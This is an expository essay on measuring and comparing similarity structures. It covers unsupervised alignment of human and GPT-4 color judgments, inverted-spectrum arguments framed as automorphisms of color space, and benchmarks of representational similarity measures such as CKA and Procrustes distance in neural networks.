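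Color solids have existed for a long time, but *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) gives two reasons for still taking the first step with color. The method can test whether the old models hold across people, and it can detect people whose color space differs. It may be even more useful for taste and smell, where the relations are much less obvious. Most people could predict that red will seem closer to orange than to blue, but it is harder to predict whether they would rate a dry red wine as more similar to a sweet red or to a dry white.

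*Is my "red" your "red"?*, by Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), is the program's main study of color. They recruited people online and kept 426 with typical color vision (color-neurotypical) and 257 who reported color blindness and passed a screening test (color-atypical). Most of the second group probably had some red-green deficiency. On each trial, two colored disks appeared together for a quarter of a second, and the participant rated how different they looked. The 93 colors made 4,371 pairs, including each color paired with itself.

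Nobody rated more than 162 of these pairs, far too few to build a table for each person, so Kawakita and colleagues pooled people into groups of 128 and took 75 ratings from each person. This gave 9,600 ratings per group, or about two for each pair of colors. They then fitted each color to a point in a 20-dimensional space so that the distances between points approximated the ratings. The fitted distances satisfy all the axioms of a metric whether or not the raw ratings did. For example, every color is at distance zero from itself, regardless of how people rated identical pairs, which the experimenters had, unusually, included.

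For each comparison they drew 20 random pairs of groups, ran the alignment 200 times for each pair of groups, and kept the plan with the lowest GWD. These are the average matching rates, along with the Pearson correlation between the two tables in one example of each comparison:

| Groups compared | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Correlation in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurotypical groups | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
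| Two atypical groups | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | |

Within each population, the method finds the exact color about half the time and usually picks a similar one otherwise. Between the populations, it does little better than guessing, despite the correlation of 0.66. The alignment probably fails because greenish and reddish colors lie close together in the fitted space of the atypical groups.

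The comparisons within each population control for two other possible causes of the failure. The alignment could fail without any difference between the populations if the ratings were too noisy, or if the atypical color space were so symmetrical that many pairings fit it equally well. In either case, two atypical groups would also fail to match each other, but they match slightly better than two neurotypical groups do. These controls make the result much more convincing than the 3.8% would be on its own.

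The comparison between neurotypical and atypical participants doesn't control for a difference in the task. Neurotypical participants rated each pair from 0 to 7, while atypical participants used a scale from −4 to +4 without a zero and saw the disks in a different arrangement. This probably matters little, since both scales have eight steps.

A matching rate of 3.8% also does not mean that about 96% of colors look different to the two populations. As systems A and C show, a modest difference can change which alignment is best, and nearly every label can then be mismatched. The GWD is better evidence of the size of the difference, and Kawakita and colleagues report that it was consistently higher between the populations than within either of them.

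### How correlation and matching come apart

Kawakita and colleagues also simulated pairs of structures. The two tables in each pair correlated at about 0.7, but the matching rate ranged from nearly perfect to chance. In other simulations from the same laboratory, structures correlated at 0.9 but failed to align.

The correlation between two tables of distances measures how much they disagree, but the matching rate depends on where they disagree. Suppose that a set of colors falls into a few tight clusters, such as reds, greens and blues, and that the second structure scrambles the colors inside each cluster. The correlation stays high because the large distances between clusters dominate it, but one red can no longer be told from another. Suppose instead that the second structure keeps every color in its place and adds an independent error to each distance. The correlation may fall as far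 as it would with milder scrambling, but the correct pairing may still give the best match, because each of 93 colors has 92 distances to the others, and over so many distances the errors can largely cancel.

A year earlier the same group had shown this with language models. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2024), they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 93 colors as hex codes, which are strings such as #FF0000 for pure red, and asked for a rating of each pair from 0 to 7. They also computed the differences between the colors in two standard color spaces. RGB consists of the settings for a screen's red, green and blue light. LAB is meant to follow perception more closely, and they measured differences in it with the industrial formula CIEDE2000. Then they compared all four tables with that of the neurotypical participants:

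| Compared with neurotypical people | Spearman correlation | Top-1 matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB's correlation is only 0.06 below GPT-4's and clearly above GPT-3.5's, but its matching rate is the lowest of the four, 87 percentage points below GPT-4's. LAB must put some differences in a different order from people, which is consistent with its correlation of 0.71. Exaggerating large differences, as diminishing returns would suggest, can't be the whole explanation for its poor matching, because stretching the differences without changing their ranking never makes another one-to-one pairing fit better than the correct one.

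GPT-4's rate of 91.4% can't be compared with the 51% found between groups of people, because the human ratings used in the GPT-4 comparison were much less noisy. The 2024 language-model study averaged the ratings of all 426 neurotypical participants, which gives up to about 16 people per pair of colors, while the groups of 128 supplied about two ratings per pair. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 shares people's color structure better than people share it with one another.

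Kawakita and colleagues are cautious in interpreting the match for GPT-4. The prompt asked for ratings of colors that "people described", and the ratings are the model's output. The researchers could not check whether its internal representations have the same geometry, because OpenAI had not made them available. The model probably learned mostly from English text, and the participants were English speakers, so a shared language may account for some of the agreement. When GPT-4 received images of the colors instead of codes, the match was slightly worse but still good.

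Those models are now several generations old. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with a different kind of test. The model sees three colors and picks which of two pairs has the larger difference, and a standard color formula supplies the correct answer. This is a reasonable test of color judgment, but it would be a doubtful test of human-like structure. The formula in the 2024 study matched people's own structure at only 4.3%, so a model could improve its score by becoming less like a person.

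Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, describe a follow-up study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi that compared sixteen image-processing networks with human color judgments, using both RSA and alignment without labels. CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, seemed to come closest to people. Igali and Shamoi instead compared networks with a model of color naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. The two versions of CLIP correlated with this model at 0.53 and 0.56, behind networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which reached 0.67. These results don't conflict, because naming colors and judging their similarity are different tasks, but they show that which network comes closest to people depends on the task.

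*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) applies the same alignment to 1,854 everyday objects. The alignment matched 26.2% of the objects in one version of CLIP to the same objects in the human data, where chance is about 0.05%. Another network, SimCLR, showed no clear correspondence with the human data.

### From matched structures to matched experiences

Kawakita and colleagues treat a successful alignment as one necessary condition for having the same experiences, and add that sufficiency may require others. Their results don't show that two people's reds look the same, and they don't claim this. They give the example of the language model, which produced a color structure that aligns with people's, and they do not conclude that it is conscious or has human qualia.

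They do conjecture that if two people's structures don't map exactly onto each other, the two people must have different experiences. This makes having the same structure necessary for having the same experience. But two random groups of neurotypical people matched on only 51% of colors, and some of the mismatch may be real variation rather than noise. Taken literally, the conjecture would then imply that these people's color experiences differ too. A usable version needs some tolerance for difference, and they don't specify one.

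Similarity judgments may also reflect more than experience. A participant who rates crimson and scarlet as close might be relying partly on the knowledge that both are called red. Kawakita and colleagues accept this and regard the fitted structure as an approximation to one aspect of color experience. GPT-4 produced an almost matching table from text codes alone, which strengthens the worry.

The results are also limited to groups. Oizumi said in the University of Tokyo press release *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the study "could not say anything about individual differences". An average over 128 people can be stable even if those people differ in ways that cancel out. The team estimates that aligning individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, nearly one for every pair of colors. Researchers have since begun to study individuals and children.

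In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to a stronger conclusion that others drew from the study, which *New Scientist* had called "the strongest evidence yet" that people have the same subjective experiences of color. He argues that two people's experiences could differ systematically and still have the same structure. Someone who sees red differently may also see every other color differently, in a way that preserves all the relations between colors. He also points to language models, which can produce the structure of normal color vision, although it doesn't follow that they experience color.

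This is a correct reply to the headline, and Kawakita and colleagues would agree with it. The two examples don't have equal force against structuralism. Lyre's theory doesn't cover when a state is conscious, so a language model with the right structure and no experience isn't a counterexample. The person with systematically different experiences would be one, if such a person is possible. But Allen attributes to the researchers the hypothesis that people with the same structure have identical experiences, which they explicitly decline to claim in the 2025 study. The alignment data can't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because they consist of relations, and the two sides disagree about whether there is more to experience than its relations.

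### Symmetry, noise and unique matches

It isn't obvious that a high matching rate measures sameness of structure, let alone of experience. The rate depends on how well the labeled pairing fits compared with every other pairing. It can be low because the labeled pairing fits badly, but also because another pairing fits better even when the labeled one fits well.

The even hue circle is the extreme case. Two observers with exactly the same circle have a GWD of zero, and twelve different plans achieve it. One plan matches all six hues with their labels, three match two hues each, and the other eight match none. If the algorithm is equally likely to end up at any of these plans, the expected matching rate is one in six, the same as chance, so on average this test does not distinguish two identical structures from two random ones.

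We can work out how much error a match can survive. Let *D* be the first table, let *D*_π be the same table after some reshuffling π of its labels, and let *E* be the difference between the second table and the first under the correct labels. Write ‖*M*‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries over all pairs. The labeled pairing is certain to win if

‖*E*‖ < ½ ‖*D* − *D*_π‖ for every reshuffling π

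The right-hand side measures how far the structure is from being symmetrical. Its smallest value for system A is 0.24. C differs from A by 0.28, so the guarantee does not apply, and in this case another matching does fit better than the one given by the labels. For the even circle the smallest value is zero, so no error is small enough for the guarantee to apply.

The quantity *E* contains both real differences between two structures and errors of measurement, and the matching rate can't separate them. The color data show the effect of measurement error. When Kawakita and colleagues drew groups of 16, 32 or 64 people instead of 128, the matching rate was no longer clearly above chance in every sample. The smaller groups came from the same population, presumably with the same color structure, but provided fewer ratings.

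The top-1 rate also depends on which colors are chosen. If a set contains two nearly identical reds, exchanging them hardly changes the table, so a very small error is enough to confuse them. Adding colors between the existing ones therefore tends to lower the top-1 rate, even for two people whose color spaces are exactly alike. The top-3 and top-5 rates partly correct for this, because a match can still count as correct when a color is confused with a close neighbor.

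A high matching rate can mislead in the opposite direction. A and B match perfectly although their distances are very different. The observer with the extreme stretch, who sees all colors as almost equally unrelated, would also match perfectly if the original color space had no symmetry and the measurements were precise enough. Anyone who thinks that the sizes of differences are part of experience should therefore look at the GWD as well as the matching rate.

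Alignability without labels is therefore different from sameness of structure. A low matching rate indicates a difference between two structures only if each also aligns with a second sample of itself, as the structures of the typical and atypical groups did. A high matching rate shows that the two structures share enough of their order, and have little enough symmetry, for the labeled pairing to fit better than the alternatives.

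This is close to the question raised by the inverted spectrum, which is whether some other assignment of colors would preserve the relations equally well. Two identical, evenly spaced hue circles should fail the test, since the relations don't determine which hue is red. Alignment between two neurotypical groups placed the correct color among the top five matches 94% of the time, which suggests that no drastic reshuffling fits human similarity judgments as well as the ordinary assignment does, at least for these 93 colors and for averages over many people.

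## Inverted spectra and the asymmetries of color space

In 1689 John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another, and the marigold the way the violet does. Both people would still call the violet "blue" and the marigold "yellow", because each learned the words from the flowers, and Locke thought nobody could find out. This seems to be the first explicit description of an inverted spectrum. The name is misleading, because reversing the spectrum would leave green where it is and wouldn't cover the many purples that the spectrum doesn't contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the usual inversion swaps opposite points on the hue circle, red with green and blue with yellow.

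Against structuralism, the argument has two premises:

1. Two people, Nonvert and Invert, could have color experiences with the same structure, although tomatoes look to Invert the way grass looks to Nonvert.
2. If an experience's place in the structure fixed its character, tomatoes would look the same to both of them.

So an experience's place in the structure doesn't fix its character. Most versions of the inverted spectrum argument have a different target and change what the two people share. In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor aimed the argument at functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects, so their two people share a functional organization. Sydney Shoemaker agreed with functionalists that causes and effects explain how similar color experiences are to one another, but held that neurophysiology determines the character of each one.

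The controversial premise is the first. Shoemaker and Block support it with a story about one person, which Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, sets out in Block's version:

1. After an operation, tomatoes look green to you and grass looks red.
2. Over many years you learn to call tomatoes "red" again, but you remember that they used to look different.
3. You lose that memory. You now speak and act like someone who never had the operation.

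If this could happen to an adult, it seems someone could also be born this way. The story is more persuasive than Locke's because it starts with a change that anyone would notice. Daniel Dennett and others doubt the later stages, because if everything now seems normal to you, perhaps the colors have gone back to looking as they did, or perhaps your memory of them is wrong. On the Frege-Schlick view, the last step, from one person to another, fails because comparing the character of two people's experiences makes no sense. The story also assumes that you end up behaving exactly as before, and whether you would depends on the shape of color space.

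### Inversions as automorphisms

Suppose that Invert has the same range of color experiences as Nonvert, but different stimuli cause them. If a stimulus looks to Nonvert to have color *a*, write σ(*a*) for the color it looks to Invert to have. When the two people compare a pair of stimuli, Nonvert's answer depends on *d*(*a*, *b*) and Invert's on *d*(σ(*a*), σ(*b*)). If they turn differences into answers in the same way, and nobody can detect the inversion, then

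*d*(σ(*a*), σ(*b*)) = *d*(*a*, *b*)

for every pair. So σ is an automorphism of color space, and not the identity, which leaves every color where it is. If color space has no other automorphism, every inversion of this kind changes some judgment of similarity.

On this basis, Kleiner holds that structuralism about a domain is true if and only if the identity is the domain's only automorphism. The inverted spectrum bears on the "only if" part. If some automorphism takes red to green, the two have the same pattern of relations to the rest of the space, so a full description of the pattern doesn't determine which of them is red. The "if" part is true because Kleiner takes structuralism to mean that no two points of a space have the same place in it. Structuralism in this sense doesn't rule out Keith Allen's case, in which two *people* have different experiences arranged in the same way.

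A structuralist could try to accommodate a symmetrical space by adopting the Frege-Schlick view of it. Red and green would differ from each other, but there would be no fact about whether one person's red matches another's red or green. This view is consistent, but it gives up the claim that a place in the structure identifies one particular experience.

The even circle of six hues has twelve isometries, and in general *n* evenly spaced hues have 2*n*. Small changes in the distances can eliminate most of them. For the observer who discriminates more finely among blues, only two of the twelve remain. One is the identity, and the other fixes yellow and blue but swaps red with green and magenta with cyan, so this observer could still have an undetectable red-green inversion. If the distance between red and magenta also increases from 1 to 1.5 units, only the identity remains.

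The same problem affects descriptions in coordinates. Chalmers points out that if a color is a triple of numbers for redness, blueness and brightness, then pure red is (1, 0, 1), but so is pure blue for someone who lists the first two axes in the other order. A cube of such triples has 48 symmetries, because its three axes can be put in six orders and each can run in either direction. A structuralist will want to add structure that distinguishes the axes. Chalmers expects the problem to return even then, because a scientist who knew the whole structure but had never seen red still wouldn't know what red is like. That argument doesn't depend on symmetry, so a structuralist has to answer it separately, perhaps by denying that there is anything further to know.

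### Color's lopsided solid

Bernard Harrison objected in 1967 that human color space lacks the symmetry that an undetectable inversion needs, and C. L. Hardin later developed the objection with evidence from color science. The best-known asymmetry is that yellow is most saturated when it is light, and blue when it is fairly dark. After a half turn of the hue circle, Invert would judge the most vivid colors she calls "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid ones she calls "yellow", the opposite of what other people say. MacLaury (1999), in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, adds that the purest examples of red, green, yellow, blue, black and white all differ from one another in lightness. Inverting either pair of hues would therefore change which chips people choose as the best examples on a standard color chart.

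The hue circle also has more discriminable steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. A half turn exchanges these two stretches, so some bluish reds that Nonvert can tell apart would look identical to Invert.

Basic color categories are also uneven. Darkened yellow becomes brown, which looks like a different color, while darkened blue still looks blue. A pale bluish red is pink, but a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one. *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories* (2026) reports that when people categorized hues at one fixed saturation and intensity, yellow covered 15.5° of the hue circle and green covered 96.0°. Degrees on this circle aren't units of perceived difference, so these figures show only how people divide the circle into categories.

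Finally, red seems warm, while green and blue seem cool.

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer accepts that a half turn would be detectable, but argues that other inversions might not be. Each of the three axes of color space (red-green, blue-yellow and black-white) can either reverse or stay as it is, which gives eight combinations, including the one that changes nothing. Vivid yellow stays lighter than vivid blue only if the blue-yellow and black-white axes reverse together or not at all. That leaves Palmer's three candidates, which the table checks against four features of human color:

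| Does the inversion preserve this feature? | Red-green | Blue-yellow and black-white | All three axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid yellow is lighter than vivid blue | yes | yes | yes |
| Blue is more steps from red than from green | no | no | no |
| Dark yellow looks brown, dark blue looks blue | yes | no | no |
| Red seems warm, green seems cool | no | yes | no |

None of the three inversions passes every test. The second row depends on how one spaces the hues. Munsell's circle, a standard arrangement of colors, puts red, yellow, green, blue and purple at equal intervals, so blue is two steps from red, with purple in between, and one step from green. The Natural Color System spaces red, yellow, green and blue equally and places the other hues by the proportions of these four they appear to contain. On that circle, all three inversions preserve the distances between hues.

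Red-green inversion leaves blue and yellow in place, so it exchanges the stretch from blue to red with the stretch from blue to green. The relevant comparison is therefore between those two stretches, and Munsell's spacing provides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites the extra steps between red and blue as evidence against red-green inversion, but it compares them with the steps between green and yellow.

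Palmer considers red-green inversion the most plausible of the three, since vivid red and vivid green don't differ grossly in lightness. Justin Broackes replies that they differ enough for people to notice. One could correct for this by also reversing black and white, but Broackes argues that people could always detect that reversal. Both accept that the two colors differ in lightness, and they disagree mostly about how much. Under an exact criterion of sameness, red-green inversion fails however small the difference is.

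Similarity judgments confirm that people's hue circle is uneven. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, analyzed nine vivid hues that are evenly spaced in HSV, a color system common in computer graphics. They scored each relabeling of the colors by how much it changes the table of pairwise differences, relative to the table's overall size. Every rotation of the nine hues scores 0.003 or less in HSV, while a rotation scores 0.26 in people's judgments.

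### Rank order, topology and richer structures

When comparing two people, requiring the same rank order of distances is a laxer standard than requiring equal distances. Within one finite set of colors, however, the two standards permit exactly the same inversions.

The proof is short. Let σ be a rearrangement of the colors that preserves the full ranking of distances, and suppose that it makes some distance larger, so that *d*(σ(*a*), σ(*b*)) > *d*(*a*, *b*). Because σ preserves the ranking, applying it to both pairs gives another inequality in the same direction:

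*d*(σ(σ(*a*)), σ(σ(*b*))) > *d*(σ(*a*), σ(*b*))

The distance therefore grows every time we apply σ. But a finite set has only finitely many rearrangements, so repeating σ eventually brings every color back to where it started. The distance is then *d*(*a*, *b*) again, although it grew at every step, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, σ can't make any distance smaller, so it preserves all of them.

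The proof requires a finite set, because doubling every position on an infinite line changes the distances but preserves their ranking. Color space is bounded, so it can't be stretched uniformly onto itself. For inverted spectra, then, it makes no difference whether color differences have sizes or only an order.

Topology permits far more mappings of color space onto itself than distance does. On nine separate colors, all 362,880 rearrangements are homeomorphisms (continuous one-to-one mappings with continuous inverses), while even a perfectly regular circle of nine has only 18 isometries. In the continuous color solid, the half turn that Hardin's evidence rules out becomes acceptable again, since a homeomorphism may stretch the yellow-green region to fit the blue-red one. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) builds a related weak structure from a yes-or-no relation of similarity,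 and its automorphisms are all the homeomorphisms. Any solid has a great many homeomorphisms onto itself, so its topology can't single out red. By Kleiner's condition, a structuralist therefore can't regard topology as the whole structure of color experience.

Adding relations can remove automorphisms but never create new ones. For example, eight evenly spaced hues (red, orange, yellow, yellow-green, green, blue-green, blue and purple) have 16 isometries. But orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while red doesn't look like a mixture. If a mapping must also take unmixed hues to unmixed hues, only eight of the 16 isometries remain, and a rotation that takes red to orange is ruled out. Kleiner suggests that adding valence, or how pleasant each color is, might further reduce whatever symmetries are left.

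This gives structuralists a reason to list as many relations as possible. Each one also has to be a relation between experiences, which is doubtful for some of the asymmetries.

### Asymmetries of experience and asymmetries of naming

Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, separates asymmetries among colors themselves from asymmetries between colors and other things, such as warmth. It is hard to imagine something looking orange, as oranges now do, without looking like a mixture of yellow and red, but easier to imagine a red that seems cool. If warmth isn't essential to the look of red, someone could have red and green inverted and the feelings of warmth and coolness inverted along with them, so that tomatoes would still seem warm.

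Brown and pink raise a similar question. Block suggests that people might be genetically disposed to give pale red its own name but not pale green. Creatures with almost the same color experience could find both names equally natural. If Block is right, a difference in naming doesn't show an asymmetry in experience. This reply works less well for asymmetries in lightness and in discriminable steps. Someone who can't tell two bluish reds apart lacks more than a name for the difference.

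Asymmetries can also exist without anyone noticing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* explain that "detectable" here means detectable in principle, and that the differences in behavior might be extremely subtle. Some genetic changes put the pigment of one type of cone into another, and Palmer argued from this that a few people with apparently normal vision should have two pigments exchanged and therefore have red and green reversed. According to the same notes, such cases now seem unlikely.

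If a structuralist requires an exact match, even an unnoticed asymmetry in color space is enough to show that an inversion changes the structure. If the structuralist tolerates small differences, the inversion must change the structure by more than the tolerance. Xu and Kanan looked for the relabeling that changes the similarity structure least while moving at least half of the colors by more than a quarter of the set's diameter. For human judgments of the nine vivid hues, this relabeling had a difference score of 0.085, well below the 0.26 for a rotation. A criterion that ignored differences of up to 0.1 would therefore count a drastic rearrangement of these hues as the same structure.

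A relabeling can change the distances between colors very little without being an inversion. Alignment without labels succeeds between groups of typical viewers for the set of 93 colors. When a standard color space supplies the distances for this set, the relabeling that changes them least scores only 0.0025, because it swaps nearly identical colors. Relabelings that move many of the 93 colors a long way score at least 0.31. The near-symmetry of the nine hues therefore comes partly from the choice of colors.

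### Creatures with symmetrical color spaces

Shoemaker and Block reply that even if human color space has no symmetry, some other creature's might. Shoemaker's example is a creature that sees only black, white and grays. If the grays are evenly spaced, reversing the scale preserves every difference between shades. Block argues that a functionalist can hardly accept that human experiences are functional states while those of another race are not. A structuralist who claims to say what the character of experience *is* has the same difficulty. Such creatures don't threaten the weaker claim that human color experiences happen to have distinct places in color space.

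David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon deny that symmetrical creatures of this kind are possible. They claim that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and that an experience outside an asymmetrical space would have no phenomenal character. This claim is part of their broader case, in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum* (2000), that every possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound. On their view, the character of a color experience comes from what it represents, which depends on its conceptual role. Dennett argued similarly in 1993 that red seems to have a "personality" because of its many associations, and that creatures without such landmarks wouldn't think one color experience differed in character from another.

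If Hilbert and Kalderon are right, no creature could have an undetectable inversion by rearrangement. But their claim is hard to accept for the gray scale. A creature that sees evenly spaced grays can tell the two ends apart and either end from the middle, yet their claim implies that nothing looks any way to this creature, and that making one gap slightly wider would give it visual experience. By Kleiner's condition, their claim about quality spaces is equivalent to saying that structuralism is true of every possible quality space, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubts structuralism.

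Nearly symmetrical color structures occur in artificial systems. *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia* (2025) reports that high-performing vision models learn the symmetry of HSV, which is absent from human brain data. The symmetry is probably only approximate. Xu and Kanan tested 93 representations from 12 vision models and found that none was exactly symmetrical, although five of the models had at least one layer that was closer to symmetry than human judgments are.

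### Shifts and unfamiliar colors

People with normal color vision differ in a way that resembles a small inversion. In a 1968 experiment, the wavelength that looked pure green, with no blue or yellow in it, varied from 490 to 520 nanometers among 50 people. A light that looks pure green to one person can therefore look bluish to another. This shift can be detected by asking people what they see, whereas the inversion Locke described is undetectable. The two people's experiences may still have exactly the same structure, with different lights at corresponding places.

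Structuralism can hold that two people have the same experience of pure green even though different lights cause it in each of them. It can even allow a complete red-green inversion, provided that color space is asymmetrical. Tomatoes would then have the place in Invert's structure that grass has in Nonvert's, and Invert's judgments would reveal the inversion.

A harder case for structuralism involves experiences that Nonvert never has. Shoemaker suggests that the things we call "blue", "yellow" and "white" might appear to someone else in ways we wouldn't recognize as colors, while that person still judges yellow to be more similar to white than blue is. This case doesn't rearrange Nonvert's color space, so it doesn't matter that the space has no automorphisms. All of Hardin's asymmetries could reappear among the unfamiliar qualities. Both people's spaces can satisfy Kleiner's condition,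 and premise 1 of the inversion argument would still be true.

An objection from Sundström also covers this case, because it doesn't depend on symmetry. Suppose two people in the same language community use "looks green" in exactly the same way. They then presumably mean the same by it and believe what they say, so they make the same judgments about how grass looks. But if grass looks different to them, at least one of them is constantly wrong about how things look and has no way to notice. Shoemaker avoids this result by distinguishing the color grass appears to have, which is green for both people, from a further "appearance property" that differs between them. Sundström doubts that people perceive any such property in addition to color. A defender of unfamiliar colors needs either that property or some other account of what the two people believe.

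## How far the measures disagree on real systems

Two real systems never match exactly, so researchers have to compare partial scores. The measures can rank the same systems differently, as Spearman RSA and CKA did for systems A, B and C. To decide which measure to trust, researchers need cases with independent evidence of which systems are alike. Most of these cases involve artificial networks, because researchers can train dozens of them, damage them in controlled ways and test what they can still do.

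### Random starts and deleted components

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They tested linear CKA, Procrustes distance with rescaling, and PWCCA, a weighted version of CCA.

One test of specificity used copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random starting point. Such copies behave very similarly, so layer 7 of one copy should be closer to layer 7 of another than to distant layers of its own network. By PWCCA, the two seventh layers were farther apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in the same network. CKA gave the expected result when the other layer in the same network was as near as layer 4 or 10, and Procrustes distance did so when it was four or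 five layers away.

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components (the independent directions in which the responses vary) from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the responses varied least. At each stage, a simple classifier used the remaining responses to judge whether a sentence from a movie review was positive or negative. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. A change counted as detectable once the measured difference was larger than that between networks trained from two random starts.

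| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA does badly here because weak directions hardly affect it, even when they carry information that the classifier needs.

Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances between representations correspond to larger differences in accuracy. When the networks differed in layer depth and random initialization, CKA had the highest rank correlations on language tasks (0.88 and 0.91) and PWCCA the lowest (0.76 and 0.83). When they differed in deleted components, PWCCA had the highest correlation (0.87) and CKA the lowest (0.75). Procrustes was within 0.02 of the highest each time. But on a stress test of how the models handle numbers in sentences, no measure's correlation was above about 0.12. A survey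 by Klabunde and colleagues describes another study, in which researchers deleted neurons from image networks and found that Procrustes and CKA tracked the effects on function better than CCA did.

### Changing CKA without changing the output

CKA can also fall sharply when a network's function stays the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) sampled 10,000 points from each of two neighboring 1,000-dimensional cubes, then slid one cube away from the other. The points within each cube kept their relative positions, but CKA between the old and new arrangements soon fell below 0.2. Their formula gives a limit of about 0.11 as the cubes move farther apart. Similarly, if six hues are evenly spaced on a flat circle and blue alone moves farther and farther away, CKA with the original circle falls toward 0.28.

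They also retrained an image classifier to keep the same outputs while moving the CKA scores between its layers toward chosen targets. They could make early and late layers look very similar, or make all the layers look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also made the chart of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree. In the case they examined, the network had moved its representations of some images from one class far away from all the others.

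Davari and colleagues hold that a good measure should track the classifier's behavior. A structuralist could disagree, because if blue moves far away from the other hues, it becomes much less similar to them, and a measure of similarity structure *should* respond. The more serious problem is that a few stimuli can have a large effect on the measure. When Davari and colleagues moved a single image's response far enough from more than ten thousand others, CKA collapsed, although nearly all the distances between responses were unchanged.

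### Larger benchmarks

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (webs of linked items). Two of its six tests check whether networks that give different answers also have different representations. The other four rely on differences that the experimenters created or could expect. In one, they trained some networks on correct labels and others on random ones. In another, they planted a clue to the answer in some of the training data. A good measure should then rate networks trained the same way as more similar than networks trained differently.

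No measure did best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a form of neighbor overlap that researchers rarely use, ranked first for images. Procrustes was always in the top half, while RSA did not stand out.

ReSi includes Procrustes distance both with rescaling, which corresponds to isometry up to scale, and without it, which corresponds to isometry. For BERT models trained on labels with different amounts of randomness, the version without rescaling was much better at telling the models apart (0.86 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect). For one type of graph network, the version with rescaling had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in output, while the version without it had a correlation of −0.18. So taking the overall size of the responses into account makes some differences between networks easier to detect and others harder.

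Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared eight measures with behavior. They used 19 image networks, some of them untrained, and 20 sets of images. For each network they trained a linear classifier on its responses, then compared the classifiers' answers and errors. This gave a table of how similarly the networks behave, which they correlated with the table of similarities from each measure. These are the average correlations for five of the eight:

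| Measure | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

CCA's low score is surprising at first, since an ideal linear classifier can undo any linear map that CCA ignores. CCA probably does badly on imperfect matches because it weights directions with almost no variation as heavily as those with the most variation. Regression is too flexible, since a trained network's responses can predict those of an untrained network quite well.

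Ways of scoring behavior correlated with one another at 0.85 on average, while measures of representation correlated with one another at only 0.58. Bo and colleagues caution that their ranking assumes a particular readout, and that other measures might rank higher for a readout that relies on a few units.

### Chance, size and convergence

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that much of the evidence was due to the networks' size.

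CKA's chance level rises with the number of units. For two tables of independent random numbers, with *n* stimuli and *d* units each, CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 93 colors and 1,000 units, two systems that have nothing in common would score about 0.91. Real responses vary in far fewer directions than there are units, so the inflation is usually smaller. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance.

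The correction shuffles one network's stimuli, so that its response to a dog might be paired with the other network's response to a bridge, and then repeats the whole search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gives the range of scores that chance can produce. If the real score is not clearly above this range, the corrected score is zero. A perfect match still scores 1.

The study applied this to 204 pairs of image and language networks, using 1,024 images with matching text. The table gives the correlation between each measure's score and the capability of the language model:

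| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Neighbor overlap hardly changes because its chance level doesn't depend on the number of units. Two unrelated networks share on average 10/1,023, or about 1%, of their neighbors. These correlations describe a trend, so a value of 0.85 doesn't mean the networks share 85% of their neighbors.

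More capable networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between them. A version of CKA that depends mainly on small distances showed no alignment after correction.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem that comparisons among nearby points can determine a whole geometry, because the agreement is only partial and 1,024 images are a very sparse sample of all possible images.

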